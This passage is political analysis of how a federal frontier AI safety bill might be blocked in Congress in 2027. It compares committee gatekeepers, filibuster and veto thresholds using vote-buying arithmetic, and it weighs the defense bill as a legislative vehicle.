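The people who can keep a bill from a vote will be Democrats, and most of them say they want federal AI rules. Maria Cantwell was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won the chamber, according to Hashim and Irwin. In October she published a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Her framework calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts but does not discuss preemption.

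A committee chair could still block a bill that most senators support. One who wants strong rules may reject a compromise that satisfies the fourth Republican, particularly if she expects a Democratic president in 2029. She would have to weigh the chance of a stronger law then against two years in which AI companies operate without a federal safety law. Because AI is improving quickly, waiting could do much more harm than it did with banking or tobacco.

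House Democrats have to choose among their own plans. Lieu and others on the party's AI commission have been preparing a framework, while Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer have separate bills. Party leaders resent Trahan and may therefore prefer the commission's framework, even if her bill has a better chance of winning support from Obernolte and other Republicans.

Disputes over which committees should lead on AI could add another obstacle. If the Senate gave a new AI committee the power to write and approve bills, its chair could replace Cantwell as the main gatekeeper. If both committees had to approve a bill, either chair could stop it. A committee that could only hold hearings would not change who can block a bill, though it might make AI harder to ignore.

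### The cheapest ways to stop a bill

Opponents will have four main ways to stop a frontier AI bill in 2027.

| Way to block | What it takes | How much room opponents have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gatekeeper refuses to schedule the bill | One committee chair or party leader | These will be Democrats, many of whom want a law |
| A filibuster | 41 senators | Three of the 44 Republicans can defect |
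| A veto, sustained in the Senate | Trump and 34 senators | Ten of the 44 Republicans can defect |
| A veto, sustained in the House | Trump and 146 representatives | About 30 of the 176 Republicans can defect |

In the vote-buying models, a gatekeeper looks like the cheapest person to win over, but in 2027 that person might be expensive. A Democratic chair who has promised AI rules would have to explain to voters and colleagues why the bill was not moving. Opponents would have a better chance of persuading a chair to delay the bill, or of encouraging a dispute between two committees.

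A veto is probably the easiest way to block a bill that Trump already opposes, because opponents then need only keep enough Republicans on his side. Groseclose and Snyder's arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much easier it is. Suppose all 44 Republican senators are indifferent to a bill, opponents make the first offers and supporters will pay up to *W* to pass it. To keep a filibuster going, opponents must make it too expensive for supporters to win over four Republicans, so they would have to pay each of the 44 a quarter of *W*, or 11*W* in total. To sustain a veto, they must make it too expensive to win over 11 Republicans, so they would have to pay each of the 44 one-eleventh of *W*, or 4*W* in total.

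Many real Republicans would oppose a new regulator without any encouragement, so both methods would cost less than this. The comparison still shows why AI companies should care so much about Trump's position. Opponents have only three votes to spare in the Senate if he is willing to sign, but ten if he is not.

Ending the filibuster would help supporters only if Trump were willing to sign a bill that fewer than four Republicans supported. That is unlikely, and Binder doubts that Democrats will change the rule. Budget reconciliation has the same weakness, and Binder expects it to be more useful for sending a message than for making law.

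Democrats may also hold votes on bills they expect to fail. Wallach expects them to pass some popular proposals that Trump will veto, to show voters what the party would do after 2028. Senate Republicans could filibuster an AI bill so that Trump would not have to veto it. A failed cloture vote might then show more about Democrats' election strategy than about which Republicans would accept a serious compromise.

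The annual defense bill offers supporters a better chance of getting past Trump, because a veto would also stop military programs that he and many Republicans want. They would still need the leaders of the Armed Services Committees to accept the AI provision and at least four Republican senators to let the package through. Industry allies failed to attach preemption to the defense bill in 2025, when their party controlled both chambers and the president openly supported them.
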